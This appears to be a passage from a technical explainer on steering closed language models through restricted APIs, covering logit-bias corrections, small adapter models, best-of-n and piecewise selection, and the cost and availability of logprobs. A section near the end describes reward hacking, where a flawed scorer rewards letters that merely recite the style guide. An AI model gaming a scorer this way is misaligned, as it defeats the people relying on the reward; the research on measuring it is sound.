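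The reading is exact only if the tuning maximised such an objective, and ordinary instruction-tuning on example answers does so loosely at best. Z_small is also an average over the answers that the small model would write. A step in a mathematics problem might usually lead a 7B model into a mistake, while a 70B model would go on to solve the problem correctly. Z_small is then low, so the offset discourages a step that the large model should take. This may partly explain why proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic problems.

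### A scorer for unfinished text

The most direct approach is to train a model that predicts the reward from the text so far. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) calls this model a prefix scorer and describes two ways to train it. In the first, which comes from an earlier method, FUDGE, the original model writes many complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. The second is adapted from DQN, a 2013 method for training programs to play video games. It trains the scorer's estimate at each position to match the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the original model's probabilities for those tokens.

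The first way needs only finished answers from the hosted model. The second can reuse answers that another model wrote, but it needs on-demand access to the original model throughout training to compute its targets.

Both ways minimise squared error, so the scorer learns the average reward, whereas the ideal correction uses the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. In the bank's case, dividing the average rewards by τ gives corrections of 0.4, 1.4 and 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, close to the ideal 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The two corrections differ more when τ is small compared with the spread of the rewards.

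A scorer that reads text and returns one number has to run once for each candidate token, so 20 candidates require 20 runs at every position. Building the scorer like a language model, with one output for every token in the vocabulary, takes less compute because a single run rates all the candidates.

### One small model trained on examples

Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, built a corrector of this shape and called the method Plugin. It needs examples of the desired text and no reward model. A small reweighting model reads the same context as the large one and produces its own probability for every token. The program multiplies the two and rescales:

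p(token) = large(token) × small(token) / sum of these products

During training, the program compares this combined prediction with the example text and adjusts only the small model. As in CPT, the small model learns what to change in the large model's output. But Plugin has no anti-expert, and its small model can start from random weights. A developer who knows the large model's vocabulary can build a small model with the same vocabulary, without finding a suitable pair of open models.

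If training succeeds completely, the product of the two models' probabilities equals the distribution of the example text. The small model's probability is then proportional to the target probability divided by the large model's, which is the same ratio that Z(token) expresses. Plugin estimates this ideal correction from good examples, while a prefix scorer estimates it from scores.

Hiranandani and colleagues derived the formula differently. They treat the large model as a classifier trained on mislabelled data, in which the correct next token for the task was sometimes swapped for another. A full table of swap probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries, so they keep only the diagonal, one multiplier per token, and use a small language model to compute the multipliers from the context. They also prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion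 to the number of training tokens. The proof assumes a convex loss, with no local minima above the global one, and neural networks don't generally satisfy this.

Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre used a similar design in an earlier method, *CombLM*. They tuned a small open model and combined it with a large one, treating the large model's weights and internal values as inaccessible.

#### What Plugin achieved

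Hiranandani and colleagues used two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Llama 3.1 8B as stand-ins for the closed model, though all three are open. They tested four tasks. E2E NLG and Web NLG involve turning structured facts into sentences, CommonGen involves writing a sentence that contains given words, and the fourth task is writing Adidas product descriptions. The training sets had 745 to 4,299 examples, and they used 40% of each to choose settings. The small model for Llama was a single-layer transformer.

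The table gives BLEU scores for Llama on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. The "fixed mixture" averages the probabilities of the large model and a small trained model in the same proportion throughout.

| Task | Llama alone | Three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Fixed mixture | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E NLG | 32.3 | 35.3 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 36.9 |
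| Web NLG | 14.5 | 20.3 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 25.4 |
| CommonGen | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 26.7 |
| Adidas | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 |

Plugin scores highest in every row, but its margin varies widely. On CommonGen it scores almost nine points above the next best method. On the Adidas descriptions it leads the small model alone by one point, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across five training runs, so that lead could be chance. The method also depends on a reasonably good large model. With the smaller GPT-2 on E2E NLG, Plugin scored 18.6 and the small model alone scored 23.8.

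Multiplying probabilities works better than averaging them here, perhaps because the product almost rules out any token to which the small model gives almost no probability. An equal average still leaves that token half the probability that the large model gave it. The comparison doesn't include proxy-tuning itself. The fixed mixture is a modified version of proxy-tuning's forerunner, DExperts, without the anti-expert, so these results don't show which of the two methods a developer should choose.

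In the Adidas task, three people also compared 100 of Plugin's descriptions with those from a prompt containing three examples. They judged Plugin's closer to the reference in 81% of cases, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was better. Hiranandani and colleagues also found that Plugin's descriptions contained 25.6% of the 50 most frequent content words in the Adidas data, compared with 13.8% for Llama's. At one point where Llama gave high probability to "running" and "products", Plugin made "recycled" the most likely word, which is the word used in the reference.

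A single small model can shift the subject matter of a text as well as its wording. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Web NLG examples about infrastructure only, then trained Plugin on examples about people. GPT-4o judged 18% of the fine-tuned model's sentences to be about people, and 71% after Plugin was applied. In a similar test on CommonGen, where the fine-tuning data featured only men, the share of sentences about women rose from 10% to 32%.

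Plugin can also be combined with a good prompt. With the larger GPT-2 on E2E NLG, an automatic prompt-search method scored 22.9, Plugin alone scored 24.7, and the two together scored 45.3. Making the small model deeper didn't help, because with 2 to 12 layers it began to memorise the few thousand examples. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 Small helped considerably.

None of the tasks required much reasoning. Hiranandani and colleagues expect the method to struggle with tasks that do, because it changes the token probabilities but not the large model's internal computation. The method suits a brand's tone of voice well, since tone depends largely on word choice.

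### One bias for every position

Cohen and colleagues simplify much further. They learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add the same numbers at every step, whatever the context, so no second model runs during generation.

The ideal correction, log Z(token), changes with the context. If it changed only by a constant added to every token's correction, a fixed bias would reproduce the ideal steered model exactly. Since it changes in other ways too, Cohen and colleagues aim for an average. They define a token's value as the average of exp(r/τ) when that token is inserted at a random position in a random answer and the original model writes the rest.

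Nobody has to insert anything to measure this. The program samples complete answers (called rollouts) from the original model, scores them and picks random positions in each. The estimate for a token is

Ẑ(token) = (1/M) Σ exp(r/τ) / p(token | text so far)

where M is the number of positions picked, and the sum runs over those at which the token occurred. Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that the model writes some tokens far more often than others.

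To see how the division works, suppose the bank samples 1,000 letters and looks only at the word after "We thank our". About 240 letters have "clients" there, and the reviewer approves 168 of them. Another 670 have "customers", and the reviewer approves 134. If an approved letter counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, then

- "clients" gets 168 / 0.24 / 1,000 = 0.7
- "customers" gets 134 / 0.67 / 1,000 = 0.2

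These are the two approval rates. Each token's bias is the logarithm of its estimate, shifted so that the biases average zero, so the bias for "clients" is log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 higher than the bias for "customers". In practice, the program first adds a small constant to every estimate. Otherwise a token that never appeared would have a bias of minus infinity, and a rare token that succeeded once by chance could have a very large one.

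The calculation uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, whereas Plugin, like basic proxy-tuning, needs the whole vocabulary's.

### What the guarantee requires

Cohen and colleagues prove that the fixed bias raises the average reward by at least

(V₀/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − Rε√(T/8)

The reward lies between 0 and R, and T is the number of tokens in an answer. V₀ is the variance of the reward among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It matters because steering can't gain anything on a prompt where every answer gets the same reward. The first term is a gain the ideal correction is certain to achieve, and the second is the most that using one bias everywhere can lose.

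That shortfall depends on ε, which limits how far the fixed bias can be from the ideal correction. In a given context, this distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across tokens, after removing any constant shared by all tokens. It must be no more than ε in every context that the ideal steered model can reach.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, so R = 1, with τ = 1 and answers of 200 tokens. Let V₀ be 0.25, its highest possible value, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time on every prompt. The first term is then 0.25 × 0.632 = 0.158. In the second, √(200/8) = 5, so the guaranteed gain is 0.158 − 5ε, which is positive only if ε is below about 0.03.

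That condition is very strict. Suppose the ideal correction raises "clients" by 0.5 in ordinary letters and leaves it unchanged in letters about e-mail software. A fixed bias of 0.25, halfway between, would be off by 0.25 in both, so this one word alone would exceed the limit about eightfold. Longer answers make the condition stricter. On a test where the model is right 30% of the time and writes up to 1,024 tokens, ε would have to be below about 0.012.

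The theorem explains when a fixed bias should work: the useful correction must be nearly the same everywhere, and the model's answers must vary enough in quality to leave room for improvement. It can't establish that any real task meets these conditions, and Cohen and colleagues don't report a measured ε. A negative bound means only that the theorem guarantees nothing, not that the bias will do harm. The theorem also doesn't cover their accuracy experiments, because it requires a reward between 0 and R. Those experiments use a reward of 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, which makes exp(r/τ) equal to 1 or 0 and removes the need to choose τ. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a fixed bias is useful.

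### What the fixed bias achieved

To measure accuracy, Cohen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (the arithmetic word problems that Liu and colleagues called GSM) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They compared the full bias with the unmodified model, a coarser bias with one value for each of 32 groups of tokens, and reinforcement learning with LoRA. LoRA trains about 10 million values, compared with roughly 128,000 for the full bias.

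On MATH, the full bias raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1%, a larger gain than chance would explain on 5,000 test problems. On GPQA, it raised accuracy from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. The coarse bias added one and LoRA added four. Cohen and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 13 points either way for each GPQA score. On GSM8K, where the unmodified model scored 33.9%, they describe the improvement as less clear than on the other two tests.

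They also tried to make solutions to MATH problems shorter without losing accuracy, using three models. The table gives the average length in tokens.

| Model | Unmodified | Fixed bias | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The bias shortened Gemma's solutions by 5% and Llama's by 8%. It didn't make Qwen stop sooner. Qwen's solutions averaged almost 1,024 tokens, the limit, with and without the bias, so most of them presumably ran until the program cut them off. LoRA could teach the models when to stop. It reduced Gemma's solutions to about six tokens, hardly more than the answer itself.

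Much of the improvement on MATH probably comes from ending solutions cleanly, and little from better mathematics. Cohen and colleagues measured how much the bias changed the probability of each token that the steered Llama wrote, and found that it made 137 tokens more likely and 5,602 less likely. Among the tokens with the largest increases were the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", which the test software treated as a signal to stop. The bias made "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson" less likely, along with web links and phrases typical of forum posts. According to Cohen and colleagues, the unmodified model often finished a solution and then kept writing the kind of text that surrounds worked solutions on web pages.

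Some of the biases are accidents of the data. The number 453 and the geometry label "AC" gained probability, while 846 and "AE" lost it, though neither label is more correct than the other. The bias for short answers also discouraged the word "Check", because checking a result makes the answer longer. A fixed bias discourages all checks equally, including those worth the extra length.

For the bank, a fixed bias would handle "clients" and exclamation marks well, and it might shorten the letters a little.

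### What the adapter and the bias need from an API

Like most of the proxy-tuning research, these experiments used open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. Hiranandani and colleagues state that commercial models don't give access to token logits and argue that providers should offer it. Cohen and colleagues applied their biases through vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own machines, which lets users change every logit rather than only the 300 that OpenAI allowed in 2024. About 1.3% of Llama's 128,256 tokens, or more than 1,600, had learned biases that stood out clearly from the rest. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain with only the 300 largest biases.

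Learning the bias also requires many solutions. For MATH, Cohen and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each training problem. The standard training set has 7,500 problems, so a customer of a hosted model could have to pay for up to 480,000 solutions to gain about three percentage points. Trying other values of τ or the smoothing constant costs nothing extra, because the program can reuse the same solutions.

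The API must return token probabilities for each of those solutions, because the estimate divides by them. If an API accepts a logit bias but returns no logprobs, a customer could apply a bias of this kind but could not learn it by this method.

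## What can be steered when the API returns only text?

When an API returns only finished text, a third party can still use best-of-n selection. Its program sends the same prompt n times, scores each answer with a small local model, and returns the one with the highest score.

### Choosing among whole answers

Suppose that 5% of the letters the hosted model writes for the bank follow the whole style guide, and that the bank has a scorer that always recognises them. A single letter fails with probability 0.95, so 16 independent letters all fail with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. Best-of-16 therefore produces a letter that follows the guide 56% of the time, and best-of-64 does 96% of the time.

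The bank could also keep requesting letters until one passes. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this rewind-and-repeat. If 5% of letters pass, the bank needs 20 letters on average, but about one time in 20 it needs more than 58.

Neither approach has much effect unless the answers differ. If a customer asks for the capital of France 16 times, the answers will be nearly identical, so the scorer will have almost nothing to choose from.

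### How far selection moves the model

The KL divergence, which measures how far a steered model is from the original, has a simple limit for best-of-n. Imagine ranking every answer the model could write by its score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected answers gives

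KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, which is close to the true value when every possible answer is very unlikely and can be far too high otherwise. The bank's scorer only separates letters that pass from letters that fail. Best-of-16 raises the share that pass from 5% to 56%, so the divergence is

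0.56 × log(0.56/0.05) + 0.44 × log(0.44/0.95) ≈ 1.0

However many letters the bank samples, it can't exceed log 20, or about 3.0.

If the same scorer picks the best-of-n answer and compares it with a single ordinary answer, best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16. The 16 candidates and the ordinary answer all come from the same model, so each of the 17 is equally likely to score highest, and the ordinary answer does so one time in 17.

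In small examples they could calculate exactly, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n selection had nearly the same win rate at a given divergence as the ideal correction, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/τ). The bank can therefore come close to the ideal correction's result without seeing any probabilities.

### Selecting in pieces

The program can request several short continuations instead of complete letters, score them, keep the best and ask the model to continue from there. Suppose a letter has four paragraphs, and each follows the guide half the time, independently of the others. One letter in 16 then follows the guide throughout, and best-of-16 finds such a letter 64% of the time after the model has written 64 paragraphs. If the program instead samples four versions of each paragraph and keeps the best, all four paragraphs follow the guide 77% of the time,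 and the model writes only 16 paragraphs.

Blockwise selection is harder with real text, because an early paragraph affects the later ones and a scorer may not be able to judge a fragment. Still, Beirami and colleagues report that it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

Whole-answer selection works with any API that returns text. Piecewise selection needs the model to continue text that the program supplies. The program can do this through prefill, which providers can remove, or through an older type of API that continues its input. It could instead paste the draft into the prompt and ask for the next paragraph, but the model might rewrite or repeat the draft.

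### BBox-Adapter on GPT-3.5

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, trained scorers with only 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights to steer GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service. During training, the program gives the scorer one good answer together with several that the hosted model wrote. It then adjusts the scorer to reduce

−g(good answer) + log Σ exp(g(answer))

where g is the score and the sum runs over the whole group. The loss falls as the good answer's score rises above the others. If training succeeds completely, g equals the logarithm of an answer's probability in the target data divided by its probability under the hosted model, plus a constant. Plugin estimates the same ratio one token at a time, but it needs the hosted model's probabilities to do so, whereas BBox-Adapter needs only samples.

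Training runs in rounds. After each round, the steered model writes new answers, and those that fall short become the next round's bad examples. The good examples can be the dataset's own solutions, answers GPT-4 picks from the model's output, or both.

The program builds an answer sentence by sentence and keeps the three best partial answers. In one arithmetic problem, a plane flies to Greece on three-quarters of its trips and divides the rest equally between France and Germany. A second plane makes 44 trips, half as many as the first. GPT-3.5 alone answered that the first plane makes one trip to France. With the scorer choosing each sentence, the solution had 88 trips for the first plane and 66 to Greece, which leaves 11 for France.

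Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler version that chooses among complete answers. The table compares both versions with fine-tuning by the provider. StrategyQA's questions require unstated reasoning steps, and the costs are for running 1,000 questions at the prices of the time.

| Method | StrategyQA, correct | Cost | GSM8K, correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 66.6% | $0.41 | 67.5% | $1.22 |
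| Selection of whole answers | 69.9% | $2.20 | 71.1% | $3.10 |
| Selection by sentence | 71.6% | $5.37 | 74.3% | $12.46 |
| Fine-tuned by the provider | 76.9% | $7.50 | 69.9% | $28.30 |

Whole-answer selection achieved 65% of the gain from sentence-by-sentence selection on StrategyQA and 53% on GSM8K, for 41% and 25% of the price. On TruthfulQA, sentence-by-sentence selection raised the score from 77.0% to 83.6%, but fine-tuning reached 95.0%. On a set of science questions, sentence-by-sentence selection scored 79.4% and fine-tuning scored 79.0%. Sun and colleagues report the better of two scorer sizes in their main results, which probably overstates the method's performance slightly.

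Training the weights directly can still improve accuracy much more. On StrategyQA, a scorer with 0.1 billion weights raised the open model Mixtral from 59.9% to 66.1%, while LoRA with as many trained weights raised it to 73.8%.

### Weak-to-Strong Search

The expert and anti-expert from proxy-tuning can also score text without any new training. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the logarithm of the expert's probability for each token, subtracts the logarithm of the anti-expert's, and adds up these differences to score the whole text. With the small models' logits from the proxy-tuning example, writing "clients" after "We thank our" adds 1.10 to a letter's score, and writing "customers" subtracts 1.40.

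The score uses only the small models' probabilities, so the hosted model only needs to return text. The small models tokenize that text themselves, so their vocabularies don't have to match the hosted model's. Because the difference between the two small models estimates log Z, the score of a half-finished letter also roughly predicts how well the finished letter will do.

The search keeps W partial answers, samples K continuations of L tokens for each, and keeps the best W. Zhou and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's hosted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives. They set W and K to 2 and L to 100. For open models they set L to 30, but the hosted API kept nothing between requests, so the model had to process the whole text again for every continuation.

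The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 instructions with its own answers. The table gives win rates with each of two pairs of 7B models as the scorer. These rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Zephyr pair | Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert alone | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Hosted model alone | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Best-of-4, whole answers | 19.6 | 18.6 |
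| Piecewise search | 20.1 | 19.8 |

Both experts were weaker than the model they improved. Zhou and colleagues write that the search significantly outperformed best-of-n, but it led by only 0.5 points with one pair and 1.2 with the other, and by about 0.1 with either pair once the length correction was removed. Most of the benefit came from choosing among whole answers, so a customer whose API could not continue a draft would have lost little.

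Shorter pieces seem to help more, but the best length depends on the task. On the open model Llama 3 8B, with the Zephyr pair, best-of-16 raised the win rate from 22.9% to 25.4%, and a search with 30-token pieces raised it to 27.2%. When Zhou and colleagues steered models towards positive film reviews, very short pieces worked best for the search, but proxy-tuning's token-by-token offset did even better when its strength was well chosen. For summaries, pieces of intermediate length worked best, and the search beat the offset.

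### What the model almost never writes

Selection can only return text that the hosted model has generated. If 0.1% of the letters it generates follow the style guide, even a perfect scorer has only a 1.6% chance of finding one among 16. With 1,000 letters, the chance is 63%. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case in which the best answer had a probability of one in 10,000, and selection found it only with about 10,000 samples.

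A rare answer also makes the scorer's errors more damaging. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure rarity with a coverage number C. This is the average, over the answers a target model would write, of the target's probability divided by the original model's. They prove that for any selection method there are cases where its average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

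¼ √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error and C is at least 16. Suppose the target is a model that always follows the guide but otherwise writes like the original. If 5% of the original's letters follow it, C is 20, and if 0.1% do, C is 1,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.05, the minimum shortfall rises from 0.06 to 0.40.

An experiment with older and open models gives some indication of this limit. Sun and colleagues applied the scorers they had trained for GPT-3.5, unchanged, to davinci-002, an OpenAI model without instruction-tuning. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 59.6% on StrategyQA, but only from 23.7% to 23.9% on GSM8K. Mixtral's score on GSM8K hardly changed either. The models may have written too few correct solutions, or the scorers may have failed to recognise correct solutions in an unfamiliar style.

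A third party can make the answers it wants more common before selecting among them. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small open model to write advice for each request and inserts that advice into the hosted model's prompt. *ExecTune* (2026) takes a similar approach with what it calls guide models. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small models trained as critics gave written feedback to six larger coding agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps). With this feedback, the agents' solve rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

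This kind of advice is a form of prompting, so it doesn't need probabilities or prefill. It also combines well with selection. If advice raised the bank's share of good letters from 0.1% to 5%, the success rate of best-of-16 with a perfect scorer would rise from 1.6% to 56%.

### What more samples cost

Best-of-n requires the hosted model to write n answers for each one the reader sees, and the repeated requests may be noticeable in the provider's traffic. The benefit grows much more slowly than the cost. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it, though the customer pays for about 62 times as many answers.

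Coding agents have shown the same pattern. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) found that each doubling of the number of attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by about the same number of points.

Those points can still matter when a correct solution is valuable. On the same benchmark, *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports a success rate of 62.3% for an agent using the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 70.3% for a version labelled "Best@Any", which presumably chose among several attempts. Current models are stronger, so their gains may differ.

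Scoring answers also takes compute. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that scoring a group of answers with an 8B reward model took about as much compute as generating them with the 7B model being steered. Their own scorer has only a few million weights and is over ten thousand times faster. It can be this small and fast because it reads the generating model's internal values, which a text-only API doesn't return.

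Scorers that read ordinary text can be smaller when the aim is narrow. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), a study of piecewise selection, used a scorer with 66 million weights to control sentiment, one with 304 million for helpful and harmless answers, and one with 7 billion for mathematics.

### When the scorer is wrong

So far we have assumed that the bank's scorer is perfect. Suppose instead that 1% of letters end by reciting the style guide's rules, and the scorer mistakenly ranks these above all others. Another 5% actually follow the guide, and the remaining 94% do neither. The table shows how often the selected letter follows the guide.

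| Letters sampled | Perfect scorer | Flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 18% |
| 16 | 56% | 48% |
| 32 | 81% | 59% |
| 64 | 96% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 8% |

With the flawed scorer, more samples help at first, because good letters are more common than misleading ones. As the number of samples grows, almost every group eventually contains at least one letter that recites the rules, and that letter gets the highest score. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

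Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As selection by a smaller model became stronger, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Huang and colleagues and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) both report the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K with an open reward model. A scorer that hasn't been trained for the task can also do harm at small n. When Sun and colleagues used an untrained scorer on StrategyQA, the results were worse than with GPT-3.5 alone.

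More training data allows stronger selection, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward of roughly

σ √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further selection can't bring a reliable gain. If pM is 1,000, doubling the maximum gain would require increasing pM to a trillion (1,000⁴).

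Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70B gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Because the gold model was a substitute for people, the experiment doesn't establish how many human judgements a company would need.

A scorer can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Ma and colleagues had a 7B model write text in the style of particular users and compared the results with what those users had written. When they used this comparison to select the best answer, quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew. When general-purpose reward models made the selection, quality levelled off almost immediately, because those models rate overall quality and the answers were all fluent and on topic. The bank would have the same problem with a ready-made scorer, so it should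 train one on its own letters.

Even a purpose-built judge can miss most of the gain available from choosing among several attempts. On one agent benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), single attempts succeeded 76.1% of the time, and always choosing the best one would have raised the success rate to 84.4%. The verifier's choices raised it by 2.1 percentage points to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible increase.

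Several methods reduce the damage from scoring errors. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) groups solutions that reach the same final answer and considers each group's size and total score, so that one extremely high score doesn't determine the choice by itself. This suits mathematics better than letters, which have no final answer to compare. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines soft best-of-n, which allows settings between ordinary sampling and always taking the top-scoring output. *From Curiosity to Caution* treats uncertain scores pessimistically when selecting an output, and the method's accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n grew.

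Plain best-of-n may be good enough if the third party chooses n carefully. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions, a properly tuned version is optimal when the aim is to win pairwise comparisons rather than to maximise average reward. To tune n, the bank would need staff to read samples of letters selected at several values of n, since the scorer's ratings keep rising even after the letters start to get worse.

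## Which of these methods work on today's commercial APIs?

The methods so far need an API that reports probabilities, accepts biases or continues a draft, except for choosing among whole answers and adding advice to the prompt. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by using open models. One exception is a small trial of proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published.

### One letter at a time from GPT-3.5

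Liu and colleagues wanted to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of the news. The version they used had training data that reportedly ended in September 2021. They tested it on RealtimeQA, using 3,531 multiple-choice questions from news sites, dated from June 2022 to December 2023. The expert was Llama 2 7B, trained further on ten retrieved articles about each question, and the anti-expert was the same model without this training.

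OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers chose a task where only the tokens A, B, C and D matter. The program took GPT-3.5's logprobs for these letters, added the offsets from the two small models, and chose the letter with the highest sum. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives A a probability of 0.50 and C a probability of 0.40, which are logprobs of −0.69 and −0.92. If the offsets are 0 for A and 0.5 for C, the sum for C is −0.42, and the program answers C. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have different vocabularies, but this causes no problem when the program compares only four single letters.

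Steering raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. That gain is too large to be chance on so many questions, but it is only about a quarter of the 8.8 points that the small model gained from training on the same articles. The two small models were far weaker, scoring 28.4% before the extra training and 37.2% after it, when guessing would give 25%.

The set-up also favoured the method, because the expert was trained on articles found by searching for the test questions. Liu and colleagues call it an "oracle" expert and say they trained it this way to save compute. A developer would have to train on general web text from after 2021 and would probably gain less. A developer who had the right articles could also put them in the prompt, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

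The API's second limit, which matters more for the bank's letters, was that it could only start a new reply, not continue a partial one. After choosing the first token of a longer answer, the program could not have requested the second. The test on Qwen-Plus by Xie and colleagues had the same form, with "yes" and "no" in place of four answer letters. Both trials therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a handful of logprobs is enough to steer a choice between a few options on a closed model.

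### The cost of a token-by-token loop

If an API does continue partial replies, a program can steer a longer answer by calling it once for each token. The first call sends the prompt, which has P tokens. The second sends the prompt and one token of the answer, the third sends the prompt and two tokens, and so on. For an answer of N tokens, the total input is

P + (P + 1) + … + (P + N − 1) = NP + N(N − 1)/2

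With a 500-token prompt and a 400-token letter, the total is 200,000 + 79,800 = 279,800 input tokens, compared with 500 for an ordinary request. If the bank put a 5,000-token style guide in the prompt, the total would exceed two million.

Providers charge less for input that they have processed recently and kept in a cache, and in this loop almost all the input is a repeat. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives prices for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-range model released on September 22, 2026: $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the letter costs

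- 0.5 cents as an ordinary request
- 56 cents with the loop and no caching
- about 6 cents with the loop if every repeated token gets the cached price

The last figure is a best case. It leaves out any charge for writing to the cache, and providers often don't cache short prompts. On Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the minimum is 512 tokens, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. So the loop costs between 12 and 113 times as much as an ordinary request. It is also slow, because each call has to wait for the one before it. At half a second per call, the letter would take more than three minutes.

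Reasoning models make the loop more expensive. On Opus 5.5 the caller can't turn reasoning off, so any response may start with it. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for this model, including reasoning tokens. If the model reasoned for 200 tokens before each token of the letter, the bank would pay $1.60 for 80,000 tokens of reasoning to get a letter that normally costs about a cent.

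Selecting piece by piece avoids most of this. If the program requests four versions of each 100-token piece and keeps the best, the letter needs 16 calls and 10,400 input tokens. Choosing among four whole letters needs only 2,000 input tokens. Both methods produce 1,600 output tokens, so at GPT-6 Sol's prices the piecewise method costs about 3.7 cents and the whole-letter method about 2 cents, before any caching discount or reasoning tokens.

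### What OpenAI's models accept

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to the changelog entry for that day, the model returns no logprobs and accepts no custom value for temperature or for top_p. (Top_p restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share. In the bank's example, a top_p of 0.9 would exclude "patrons", because "customers" and "clients" already add up to 0.91.)

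The rule for the rest of the family depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI tells developers in its guide *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature, top_p and logprobs from any request where the effort is not "none". Some of the models don't offer "none".

| Model | Released in 2026 | Reasoning can be off | Temperature, top_p and logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
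| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI removed the settings in GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after releasing GPT-6 Sol with them. A third party that builds a product on logprobs may therefore find that the model's next version doesn't support them. The GPT-6.2 changelog lists changes to how the API treats edited conversations but doesn't mention sampling settings or logprobs. The flagship GPT-6.2 model probably still lacks them, but this is a guess based on its predecessor.

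"Only with reasoning off" is also an inference. OpenAI tells developers when to remove the settings, which implies that the settings work the rest of the time, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the guide or say there how many alternatives a caller can see.

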